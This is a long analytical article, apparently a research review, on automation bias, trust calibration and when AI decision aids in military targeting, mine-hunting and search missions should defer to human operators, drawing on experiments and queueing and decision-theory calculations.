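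The team results are weaker still because the participants never worked in teams. The researchers combined the 17 participants' recorded answers into every possible group and weighted each answer by response time. They cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions as grounds for statistical confidence, but these reuse the same people and trials. At the programmed error rate, each participant saw only about 15 wrong labels from the slow assistant.

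Independent errors can't explain the perfect score either. If eight people were each right 61.1% of the time, erred independently and had equal votes, the group would be right about 73% of the time. With the fast assistant, the same calculation gives about 50%, well below the reported 74.1%. Weighting by response time or the handling of missed answers probably accounts for much of the improvement in both cases. A navy shouldn't expect to remove the errors of a slow assistant by adding seven operators.

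The study mainly tested whether brain recordings could help correct a team's decisions after it had received wrong advice. Adding a classifier based on those recordings raised the accuracy of eight-person teams with the fast assistant from 74.1% to 81.8%, and of four-person teams with the slow one from 85.9% to 92.8%. These gains come from the same offline simulations. Before using the classifier in a live system, engineers would need to show that it still works when operators are flying the drone themselves.

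### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people relied on a robot whose advice was random. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that errors could kill children.

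| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the laboratory, a physically present robot influenced participants no more than one on a screen. Online, participants changed 67.9% of the answers that a humanlike robot disagreed with, and 65.1% when the machine showed its advice in a text box. Making the interface less humanlike would therefore reduce the machine's influence only slightly.

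If participants' initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot disagreed, the laboratory averages imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they were somewhat selective. The same calculation doesn't work for the online averages. It implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the researchers' own analysis found the opposite. Estimates like these are rough, which is why an experiment should report the two rates directly.

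Participants relied on the robot far more than its accuracy justified, but their choices were more reasonable given what they believed. Although the robot had introduced itself as fallible, online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who thinks the robot is better at the task has good reason to follow it. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't correct that belief.

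Their one clue was how often they disagreed with the machine. With two possible answers and independent errors, a person and a machine disagree half the time only if at least one of them is guessing. A person who is right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time would disagree on 34% of trials. Over the experiment's 12 trials, that means about four disagreements instead of six, a difference few people would notice. Over several hundred contacts the difference would be obvious, and a navy could monitor the disagreement rate without knowing which labels were right.

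People's own accounts can give a very different impression. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, none of the participants who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. The studies used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but people who follow a machine too readily may not describe their behaviour that way. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were not military personnel, and their memory task did not resemble real targeting, so the reversal rates are not estimates for a drone crew.

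### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and its source had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

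Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, over-reliance among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know more. If they are right, training that gives operators only a short introduction to AI could make them more credulous.

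The measure does not fully support that interpretation, because it counted a switch equally whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for most of them to follow a supposedly well-tested aid. The most knowledgeable group was also small, with only 25 participants answering both AI knowledge questions fully correctly.

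Horowitz and Kahn's switching rates are much lower than those in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, partly because Horowitz and Kahn included cases in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Their average switching rate across human and AI advice was 23%. Random advice would disagree with the participant about half the time, so if almost nobody switched after agreement, participants switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. On that assumption, the gap between the studies is much smaller than the difference between their reported rates.

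### A model in which speed also earns trust

Most of these experiments measure how accuracy affects trust, but operators also value speed. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019) includes both in a model of quantities that change over time and influence one another. The machine's speed and reliability affect trust, which affects how often people rely on the machine, which affects how well the mission goes. The model also includes how much the operator values speed relative to accuracy.

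A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to miscalibrated trust. Suppose that after each task, the operator's trust moves a fifth of the way towards a combined score that weights accuracy and speed equally. A fast assistant with an accuracy of 0.78 and a speed score of 1 has a combined score of 0.89. A slower one with an accuracy of 0.90 and a speed score of 0.6 has a combined score of 0.75. An operator who starts with a trust of 0.5 in the fast assistant reaches 0.76 after five tasks and 0.85 after ten. She ends up trusting the less accurate assistant more, and this reverses only if accuracy makes up more than about 77% of the combined score.

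Time pressure can strengthen this effect. As contacts queue up, the operator may value speed more, trust the fast assistant more and check fewer labels. The queue then shrinks, which seems to confirm that she was right to trust the assistant, and she doesn't notice the errors in the labels she didn't check.

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass calibrated their full model on data from 33 people who supervised a swarm of robots collecting targets. The model closely reproduced how often participants relied on the automation and how many targets they collected. It is useful for predicting reliance in a similar task, but it doesn't prove that trust links reliability to reliance. Hussein and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on this point. An adaptive policy that estimates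 trust therefore needs to be checked against what operators do.

### Building trust that the system deserves

Practice with known errors seems the most direct way to improve calibration, because it supplies the feedback missing from Holbrook and colleagues' experiments. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the usual experimental arrangement, in which people accept or reject a machine's judgement and then learn the true answer. Under these conditions, people trust more accurate machines more. Trainers could use the same arrangement with planted errors, including some where the operator can see evidence against the machine's judgement. They would need to tell operators the system's real error rate, because a course full of planted errors could otherwise teach operators to distrust a good system.

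Making operators answer before they see the advice seems less promising on its own. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving operators time to deliberate before showing the advice, or showing it only on request, and cite a meal-planning study in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But their own participants answered before seeing the robot's advice and still reversed most of the answers it disputed.

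Explanations may help an operator find an error, but Wood doubts that they can create warranted trust by themselves. An operator has to trust an explanation before she can use it, and one that turns out to be misleading may damage trust more than having none. Wood also warns that explanations can create a false sense of security and dull an experienced operator's intuition. Trainers can test an explanation with the measures from the first table. It should lead operators to accept fewer wrong labels without rejecting many more right ones.

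Wood proposes treating operators as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A dog handler can't explain how the animal thinks, but long experience helps her sense when it is likely to misbehave. An AI handler would attend the system's training, learn what data it uses and try to make it fail. She would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it, take responsibility for the results and help technicians investigate errors.

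Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. An error in networked software can spread across many vehicles at once, and an enemy can corrupt data or jam signals in ways that have no equivalent in a dog. Attachment can also be dangerous. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests keeping the same software but loading it into replaceable vehicles, so a handler can sacrifice the vehicle without losing a familiar partner.

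The proposal is a philosophical argument without experimental support, and its central assumption is uncertain. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes that owners are not always better at predicting what the animals will do. Familiarity might therefore raise trust without improving judgement. A software update could also suddenly make a handler's experience out of date. A useful trial would give handlers and conventionally trained operators the same planted errors, before and after an update, and compare how many each group accepted.

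## Deciding what the operator reviews and when the machine asks

Training can improve an operator's judgement, but labels may still arrive faster than she can check them. When they do, a designer has to decide which ones she sees and what happens to the rest.

### Review capacity

Suppose 80 contacts an hour reach one reviewer, which leaves her 45 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can complete only 20 an hour. The navy can assign four reviewers, send her a quarter of the contacts, slow the survey to 20 contacts an hour, or accept a weaker check.

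Even four reviewers would fall behind in practice, because they could keep up only by being busy every minute, and contacts don't arrive evenly. If arrivals are random and the checks vary widely around an average of three minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.7 minutes for five reviewers who share one queue. If each of the five has her own queue, the average wait rises to 12 minutes, since one reviewer can be idle while contacts wait for another.

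Headquarters must also divide limited staff time among many decisions. The Maven Smart System is US military software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and displays possible targets. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through exercises. According to the passage quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency claimed 20 people with Maven had matched or exceeded a targeting cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision on average.

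CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that people can validate the machine's labels in Maven, and concludes that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Whether it can depends on what a reviewer is able to verify in the time she has. The comparison with 2003 looks at output, but a fair test would also count the errors each team let through.

Having enough time does not guarantee a proper check either. Roth's *AI weapons systems are already here* quotes an Israeli officer who reviewed targets that an algorithm had selected in Gaza. The officer spent 20 seconds on each, did dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Even 90 targets would take half an hour at that rate, so the officer could have spent longer on each unless other duties filled the day. Roth blames the short reviews on the intense demand for targets. This is one person's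 account, so it can't show how common the practice was.

### The rule for asking a person

If the operator can review only some contacts, the system needs a rule for choosing them. It should ask her when the expected fall in the cost of errors is greater than the cost of the delay:

(machine's error rate − operator's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the delay

Suppose an error does 100 units of harm, the delay from asking the operator does 5, and the operator is wrong 4% of the time. If the machine has a 12% chance of being wrong about a contact, asking her cuts the expected harm from an error from 12 units to 4. That reduction of 8 is more than the 5 added by the delay, so the machine should ask. If its chance of being wrong is 7%, asking cuts the expected harm by only 3, and it should decide by itself.

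The break-even point in this example is a machine error rate of 9%. If the penalty for an error were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point would fall to 4.5%, so the machine should ask more readily when more is at stake. The penalty for delay must also include the time that other contacts spend waiting behind this one, so it is much larger for a three-minute check when ten contacts are in the queue than when the queue is empty.

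The reviewer may not have time for every case the rule recommends asking about. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove that when the system may consult an expert on no more than a fixed share of cases, it should rank them by how much asking is expected to reduce the loss, then ask about those at the top until the allowance runs out. If 30 contacts an hour pass the 9% test but the reviewer has time for 16, the designer should raise the threshold until only 16 pass. The system should leave part of the allowance unused rather than ask about a case where her answer is expected to increase the loss.

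Pugnana and colleagues also question the usual assumption that the machine must either decide alone or hand over the whole decision. In their example, a case can have any of four labels. The machine gets one clue and the expert gets another, and each clue narrows the answer to two labels. Either of them alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better, but a program that combines both clues is always right.

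On the mine-hunting vessel, asking the operator what she knows about the area may be more useful than asking her whether an object is a mine. She might know that a barge lost a load of oil drums nearby, which the sonar can't show. Combining that information with the sonar image may give a more accurate result than either her verdict or the machine's.

### Why the gain is smaller than it looks

The 4% in the example is the operator's error rate when she examines the contact properly. If she sees the machine's label first, automation bias may lead her to accept it without an independent check. Suppose she does this 40% of the time. The error rate after review is 40% of 12% plus 60% of 4%, or 7.2%. Asking her reduces the expected loss by 4.8, slightly less than the delay adds.

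Time pressure reduces the gain further because the operator makes more errors. In the table, her error rate is assumed to rise from 4% to 6% when she hurries, while the machine's error rate stays at 12% and the penalty for delay stays at 5.

| Operator | Saving from asking | Machine error rate at which asking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, checks every label | 8.0 | 9.0% |
| Hurried, checks every label | 6.0 | 11.0% |
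| Unhurried, accepts 40% unchecked | 4.8 | 12.3% |
| Hurried, accepts 40% unchecked | 3.6 | 14.3% |

A share of 40% is not extreme, since participants in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment followed bad recommendations about that often even without a countdown. Designers therefore need to measure the operator's error rate in trials with the real interface and workload. If they use a rate measured in a quiet room, the system will ask too often, which lengthens the queue and makes the operator hurry more.

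The operator's error rate also changes during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine image labellers who passed their project's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

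Their software estimates an expert's current reliability from her recent record and sends her fewer cases when that estimate falls. It made better decisions than standard methods in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in those tests were simulated. The software can score an expert's answer only if it sent her the case and someone later verified the correct answer. On a mine-hunting vessel, those verified answers would have to come from planted test contacts.

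If a tired operator's error rate rises from 4% to 8%, the break-even point for sending her a case moves from 9% to 13%. She then receives fewer cases and the machine decides more of them alone, which a commander may not want. For decisions that policy reserves for people, the navy should relieve her instead of asking her fewer questions.

### Approval, vetoes and deliberate slowing

The rule for when the machine asks the operator applies to each contact separately, but armed forces often set one arrangement for a whole mission. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the operator does not respond.

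| Arrangement | If the operator does not respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed approval | The system waits | Queues grow, or checks become hurried |
| Supervision with a veto | The system acts | Errors that nobody sees take effect |
| Adjustable autonomy | It depends on the current setting | The operator may lose track of the setting |
| Deliberate slowing | The system keeps to a pace she can follow | An opponent may exploit the delay |

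If an operator can check only 20 of the 80 contacts that arrive each hour, fixed approval leaves 480 contacts waiting after eight hours, which is another 24 hours of work. With a veto, those 480 labels take effect unchecked, and if 10% of them are wrong, 48 errors go through. A veto is much safer when the operator can still reverse the decision. If no ship will enter the channel before evening, she can spend the afternoon reviewing labels that the vessel applied in the morning.

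Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call these two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". They prefer consent, except when there is almost no time to respond, because it keeps the operator engaged and so reduces automation bias. Their article proposes experiments but reports none. The Gaza officer's account suggests that requiring consent isn't enough by itself, since each of those targets needed approval and got it.

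Adjustable autonomy changes the division of work during the mission. The vessel might label contacts by itself over flat sand and ask for approval among boulders. Cowen and Williams warn about handovers when automation is brittle, meaning that it compensates for a problem until it suddenly fails. They describe an uncrewed boat that keeps its position by increasing engine power when weed is caught around its propeller. An operator who sees only the steady position learns of the problem when the engine has reached its limit. The display should show her how much the system is compensating, so that she can take over before it fails.

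In *The Devil You Know* (2019), US Navy officers Clark and McLemore propose the terms "restrained AI" and "unrestrained AI" for orders about such changes, mainly so that everyone knows who chose which risk. Engineers slow a restrained system so that people can understand its actions, while an unrestrained system may act too fast for anyone to follow. The commander of a carrier group could lift the restraint on the ships' close-range defences in a crisis and restore it when tension eased. Clark and McLemore accept that lifting restraint increases the risk of hitting friendly forces, and that keeping it may be dangerous against an opponent who does not use it.

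Their evidence comes from the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003. Besides killing the US Navy pilot described earlier, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Another targeted an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the battery's radar with a missile. After the Navy pilot's death, the Army switched the batteries from automatic mode to one that required an operator's order to fire, and the friendly-fire incidents stopped. But Baghdad fell about a week later, so the batteries had few chances to repeat the error. Clark and McLemore doubt that the Army could have made the switch if Iraq had posed a greater threat.

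Slowing a system also helps only if the operator can use the extra time. Delaying a label by ten seconds without adding information gives her nothing more to check. In the survey example, slowing from 80 contacts an hour to 20 helps because it gives her three minutes to examine each contact's sonar images, but a stretch with 400 contacts then takes 20 hours instead of five.

### Varying human involvement in targeting

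*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal in West Point's online collection, applies adjustable autonomy to the stages of military targeting, from finding an object to deciding whether to attack it. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who wrote it at the US Army War College, expect a large war to produce thousands of possible targets in a short time, many more than analysts could inspect one by one.

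In their scheme, the commander sets how much risk is acceptable, using a control like a dial. A program combines that setting with the machine's confidence about each target and chooses how much people do:

- At the maximum level, a person verifies the machine's output at every stage before the target goes any further.
- At the moderate level, the machine carries out the earlier stages, but a person must inspect its work if its confidence is too low or the estimated risk of unintended harm is too high.
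- At the minimum level, the machine carries out all the earlier stages without inspection.

At every level, an officer makes the final decision whether to attack. The program blends its categories gradually, so a tiny change in confidence doesn't abruptly change the level.

This resembles the asking rule, except that the commander's dial replaces how serious an error would be. The two inputs leave out the human reviewer's accuracy and the length of her queue. Lowrance and colleagues say designers could add more inputs, and these two seem the most important. With the current inputs, the program could send a doubtful target to an exhausted analyst and treat the matter as settled.

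Relying on the machine's confidence is also risky. Lowrance and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to misclassify partly hidden ones in winter. If its confidence stays high when its accuracy falls, the program will reduce human checks when they are most needed. Confidence scores also don't help with targets the machine misses, which analysts can find only by spot-checking the raw images.

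The final decision could become a bottleneck, so Lowrance and colleagues would let several officers make it and pass targets from busy headquarters to quieter ones. A harder problem arises at the minimum level, where the final officer sees only what the machine has prepared and is the first person to look at it. She needs more time for each target than an officer whose colleagues have already verified the work, yet commanders would choose this level when time is short.

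Nobody has tested the scheme in the published proposal. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn how much to involve people based on whether they had to correct its past decisions. That would work badly with operators who over-rely on the machine, because the system would count every error they accepted as correct and learn to ask them less.

### A robot that learns when to ask for help

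*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy for deciding when a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area should ask for help. Twenty participants, mostly novices, each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions. When it got stuck, they could set a point on a map for it to walk to. Throughout, they also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for objects it had photographed, so they couldn't watch it constantly.

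In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed a fixed threshold rule, sending an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground in ten seconds. In the remaining session, a policy trained on 134 simulated missions decided when to alert the participant. The policy was trained partly to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

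| | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more area than with the threshold rule and sent 37% fewer alerts. Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions, and the average was slightly higher with the threshold rule, so a designer who looked only at trust scores could have kept the worse policy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people understood the threshold rule's alerts more easily because they came when the robot had visibly stopped.

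In simulations, Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that used only the two predictions and asked for help when the robot was likely to make little progress alone and a person was likely to help. The learned policy explored more area than the threshold rule, and the simpler rule achieved nearly 60% of that gain. An armed force might reasonably accept a smaller gain from a rule that its testers can read and check.

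The task was exploration, not combat, and nobody was trying to deceive the robot. When it failed to ask for help, some ground went unexplored. In a military mission the same failure might lead to a death, so designers would have to reset the penalties and repeat the tests with trained operators.

### Advice for an operator with six drones

When several machines ask for help at once, the operator also needs to know which request to answer first. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that advises one operator of six drones in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. It lists up to three recommended actions, such as checking a possible sighting, freeing a stuck drone or changing the confidence level at which drones report, and the operator is free to ignore them.

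The drones use two confidence thresholds to decide when to ask the operator. If a drone is highly confident that it has found a person, it stops and waits for the operator's decision. If it is only moderately confident, it keeps scanning around the spot and sends an alert that expires, which the operator can check if she has time. If further scanning doesn't raise its confidence, the drone moves on. This keeps weak evidence from delaying the search, but the drone may miss a person it sees poorly.

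Participants found 20% more targets with the advice and scanned 26.2% more of the search area, while their workload score hardly changed (57.5 compared with 58.9). They also adjusted the search settings 6.75 times per mission instead of 2.25. The evidence for the extra area is fairly strong, but the evidence for the extra targets is weaker because Barr and colleagues used a one-sided test (p = 0.04). The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

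Operators followed the program's advice in most cases and handled the sightings it listed before unlisted ones. The program therefore influenced which alerts waited longest, even though its advice wasn't binding. The experiment didn't include deliberately bad advice, and a military version of the program would need to be tested with such advice before anyone relied on it. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the program and 6.8 without it, but Barr and colleagues tested them with only six.

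### Is human approval a dangerous delay?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a person at the point of decision limits the whole process to human speed, and that an opponent who removes the person could act many times faster. Its main evidence comes from cyber security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between announcing a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A repair that waits overnight for review may therefore now arrive after the attack.

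The article also argues that the machine saves little time if the reviewer redoes its work, but that her approval means little if she doesn't. She can partly avoid this dilemma by checking the quarter of cases where checking helps most, or by adding information the machine lacks. The article accepts that reviewers still catch real errors in some settings, and it reasonably demands that armed forces find out which ones. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would show this.

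War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* also concludes that current oversight can't keep up with machine speed, but argues for redesigning it. It recommends that allied governments agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate these systems. Maven helped to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* adds that deterrence depends on people's ability to imagine what an opponent will do next, even where machines fight better.

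Human judgement fails too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping it while recalling a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, in which he served with a US Army Ranger platoon. Whether an operator should review a decision depends on how the machine alone compares with the machine plus a reviewer working under realistic conditions, and the answer can differ from one decision to the next.

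The case for letting a machine act without approval is strongest when the event will be over before a person can check anything. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and a useful check takes 30, waiting for approval means losing the ship. War on the Rocks accepts automated air defence as a precedent because people set its limits in advance and it works within narrow conditions. The Patriot incidents show that those conditions must include keeping friendly aircraft out of the area or identifying them reliably. A system repairing its own software is another good candidate, provided engineers can quickly undo a faulty repair.

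Requiring approval is easiest to defend when the target will still be there after the check and the attack cannot be reversed. Lowrance and colleagues note that staff usually plan deliberate attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead. A three-minute check is about 0.2% of even the shortest of those periods. A building stays in place even if an opponent has faster machines, and Roth's account does not suggest that an opposing machine forced the Gaza officer to decide in 20 seconds. US policy on human judgement over the use of force also limits how far commanders can remove such checks.

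Mobile missile launchers are the most difficult case because one may fire or drive away within minutes, while a similar vehicle nearby may be carrying civilians. Delay and error can both kill people, so any argument for faster or slower review has to address both. A force that expects many such targets should have enough reviewers on duty before the fighting starts, and send them possible launchers to review ahead of anything that can wait.

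## Building a policy that adapts to the operator

The rules so far apply the same penalties for error and delay whoever is on duty, but one soldier wants protection at almost every doorway, while another resents the delay. A trust-aware policy can use an operator's past choices to estimate her values as well as her trust, then adjust its advice or display.

### Searching a town

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a policy of this kind in a simulated town search. Each participant guided a soldier through 40 buildings, some with gunmen inside. A drone scanned the next building and reported the probability of a threat. Software then recommended whether to send an armoured robot ahead to protect the soldier. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but without it the soldier lost five health points if a gunman was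 inside. The software had earlier information about the buildings that the participant lacked, so its advice could be better than the participant's own judgement.

The mission has two conflicting goals, and the reward combines them in a weighted sum:

reward = −(health weight × health loss) − (time weight × time loss)

The health and time weights add up to 1. Suppose an injury is a health loss of 1 and deploying the robot is a time loss of 1. For an operator with a health weight of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 from sending the robot and 0.8 times the probability of a threat from going in unprotected. The robot is therefore worth sending when that probability exceeds 0.25. For an operator with a health weight of 0.6, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

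The first operator counts an injury as equal to four deployments, or a minute of delay, and the second as equal to one and a half, or about 22 seconds. Any fixed threshold implies an equivalence of this kind, though many people would object to measuring an injury in seconds. At a building with a 50% chance of a threat, the two operators want opposite advice, though neither has miscalculated.

### How the software models trust

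The software treats the search as a Markov decision process whose state is the operator's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two actions are to recommend using the robot and to recommend going in without it. To predict the outcome of each recommendation, the software needs models of how trust changes and how it affects what the operator does.

Trust follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Average trust is α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts vary from person to person, and the amount for a failure is usually larger.

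If α is 6 and β is 4, trust is 0.60. From there, a success that adds 1 to α raises trust to 7/11, or 0.64, while a failure that adds 2 to β lowers it to 6/12, or 0.50. Later experiences change trust less because α and β have grown. If α were 60 and β were 40, the same failure would lower trust only to 0.59.

The model counts advice as a success if, in hindsight, it gave the operator at least as good a result as the alternative would have. Sound advice with an unlucky outcome therefore lowers trust. For example, if the threat probability is 10%, advice to go in unprotected is right for both operators, but if a gunman is there, trust falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

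For cautious operators this happens often. With a health weight of 0.8 and a 30% threat, the software should recommend the robot. But seven times out of ten the building is empty, so the robot has wasted 15 seconds and the advice counts as a failure. On average, this one correct recommendation lowers trust from 0.60 to 0.54. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2024) found the same effect in simulations. Trust was low when threats were rare and the operator and the software were both extremely averse to risk, even though their values matched.

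The second model predicts whether the operator will follow a recommendation. She may do so because she trusts it, or because she would have chosen the same action anyway:

probability of accepting = trust + (1 − trust) × probability of choosing that action unaided

The unaided probability is 1/(1 + e^(−κd)), where d is how much better the action is by the operator's own values and κ is how consistently she picks the better option. If κ is 0, she chooses at random. The examples here use a κ of 10, equivalent to the setting in Bhat and colleagues' simulations.

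At a 50% threat, the operator with a health weight of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.2 if she sends the robot and 0.4 if she goes in without it. She would send it 88% of the time without a recommendation, and 95% of the time if she is advised to and her trust is 0.60. The operator with a weight of 0.6 would send it only 27% of the time without a recommendation, and 71% of the time with one at the same level of trust.

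The software chooses its advice by working backwards from the last building, where only the expected loss at that building matters. At earlier buildings, it also counts the value of being trusted later, so it may accept a slightly worse result now if this makes the operator more likely to follow later advice. Bhat and Shi describe an experiment by Min Chen and colleagues in which a robot arm moved easy objects first to build its partner's trust and left the harder ones until trust was high.

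### Inferring the operator's values

The software starts without the operator's weights, so it infers them from her choices using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The method is called "inverse" because it works back from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it.

Suppose the software assigns equal probability to health weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.70, so if the software accounts for only the current building, it recommends the robot when the threat exceeds 43%. At a building with a 50% threat, it recommends the robot and the operator refuses. An operator with a weight of 0.8 would refuse about 5% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.6 about 29%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her weight is 0.6 rises from 50% to 86%.

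After this single refusal, the average estimate falls to 0.63 and the threshold for recommending the robot rises to 59%. At the next building with a 50% threat, the software would reverse its advice and recommend going in unprotected. Bhat and Shi's software makes the same calculation over the whole range of possible weights, so one refusal may have less effect than it does here.

Acceptance reveals much less. If the operator had accepted, the probability that her weight was 0.8 would have risen only to 57%, because she might have accepted out of trust. If her trust were 0.95, the probability would have risen only to 51%. An operator who accepts everything therefore gives the software almost no information about her values, and its advice continues to reflect its starting estimate.

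The calculation also treats every refusal as evidence about the operator's values. An operator might refuse the robot because she has just watched the gunmen leave by the back door. Unless she can report this, the software will lower its estimate of how much she cares about injuries and give riskier advice at the next building.

### What the experiments found

In March 2024, Bhat and Shi presented results from two experiments with 54 University of Michigan students. Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the software. One version had fixed weights and assumed that the student shared them. Another learned the student's weights but used them only to predict her trust and behaviour. The third, adaptive version learned her weights and based its advice on them.

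In the first experiment, with 30 students, the software started with a good estimate of people's values, which came from earlier participants in the same task. In the second, with 24 students, it started by treating every possible weight as equally likely.

| | Good estimate, fixed weights | Good estimate, adaptive | No estimate, fixed weights | No estimate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
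| Buildings where participant followed advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the software (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Without a good starting estimate, adaptation clearly raised trust and agreement and reduced workload. Learning the participant's weights without acting on them made little difference (average trust was 0.45), so the benefit came from changing the advice. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier study of 12 students, in which trust and agreement were also highest with the adaptive version.

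Performance did not improve significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest in their 2024 chapter that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they behaved much the same whatever the software advised. If so, agreement rose mostly because the software had adapted to the participants.

Adaptation did not help when the starting estimate was good. Trust and agreement were almost unchanged, and participants said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the one with fixed weights. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the software harder to predict. Performance was also lower on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

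Fixed weights based on good data also earned more trust (0.73) than adaptation that started without data (0.65). The figures come from different groups of students, so the comparison is rough. Still, an armed force might do better to study how its operators weigh time against injury before paying for software that learns this during a mission. Bhat and Shi point out that their students were fairly alike, so the average was a good guess for each student. A more varied force would benefit more from personal estimates.

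The comparison in the second experiment may also overstate the benefit of adaptation. In the 12-student study, the fixed versions took their weights from the same uniform starting estimate, whose average is 0.5. If the 24-student experiment did this too, the fixed software gave health and time equal weight, although most people care more about health. In the scaled example above, software with a weight of 0.5 would never recommend the robot, so almost any adjustment towards the participants' preferences would be an improvement.

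The gain of 0.23 in average trust came from a dangerous mission, with gunmen in 23 of the 40 buildings, and may be much smaller in a less dangerous one. In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a mismatch in values harmed trust much less when 30% of buildings contained a threat than when 70% did.

### Changing what the operator sees

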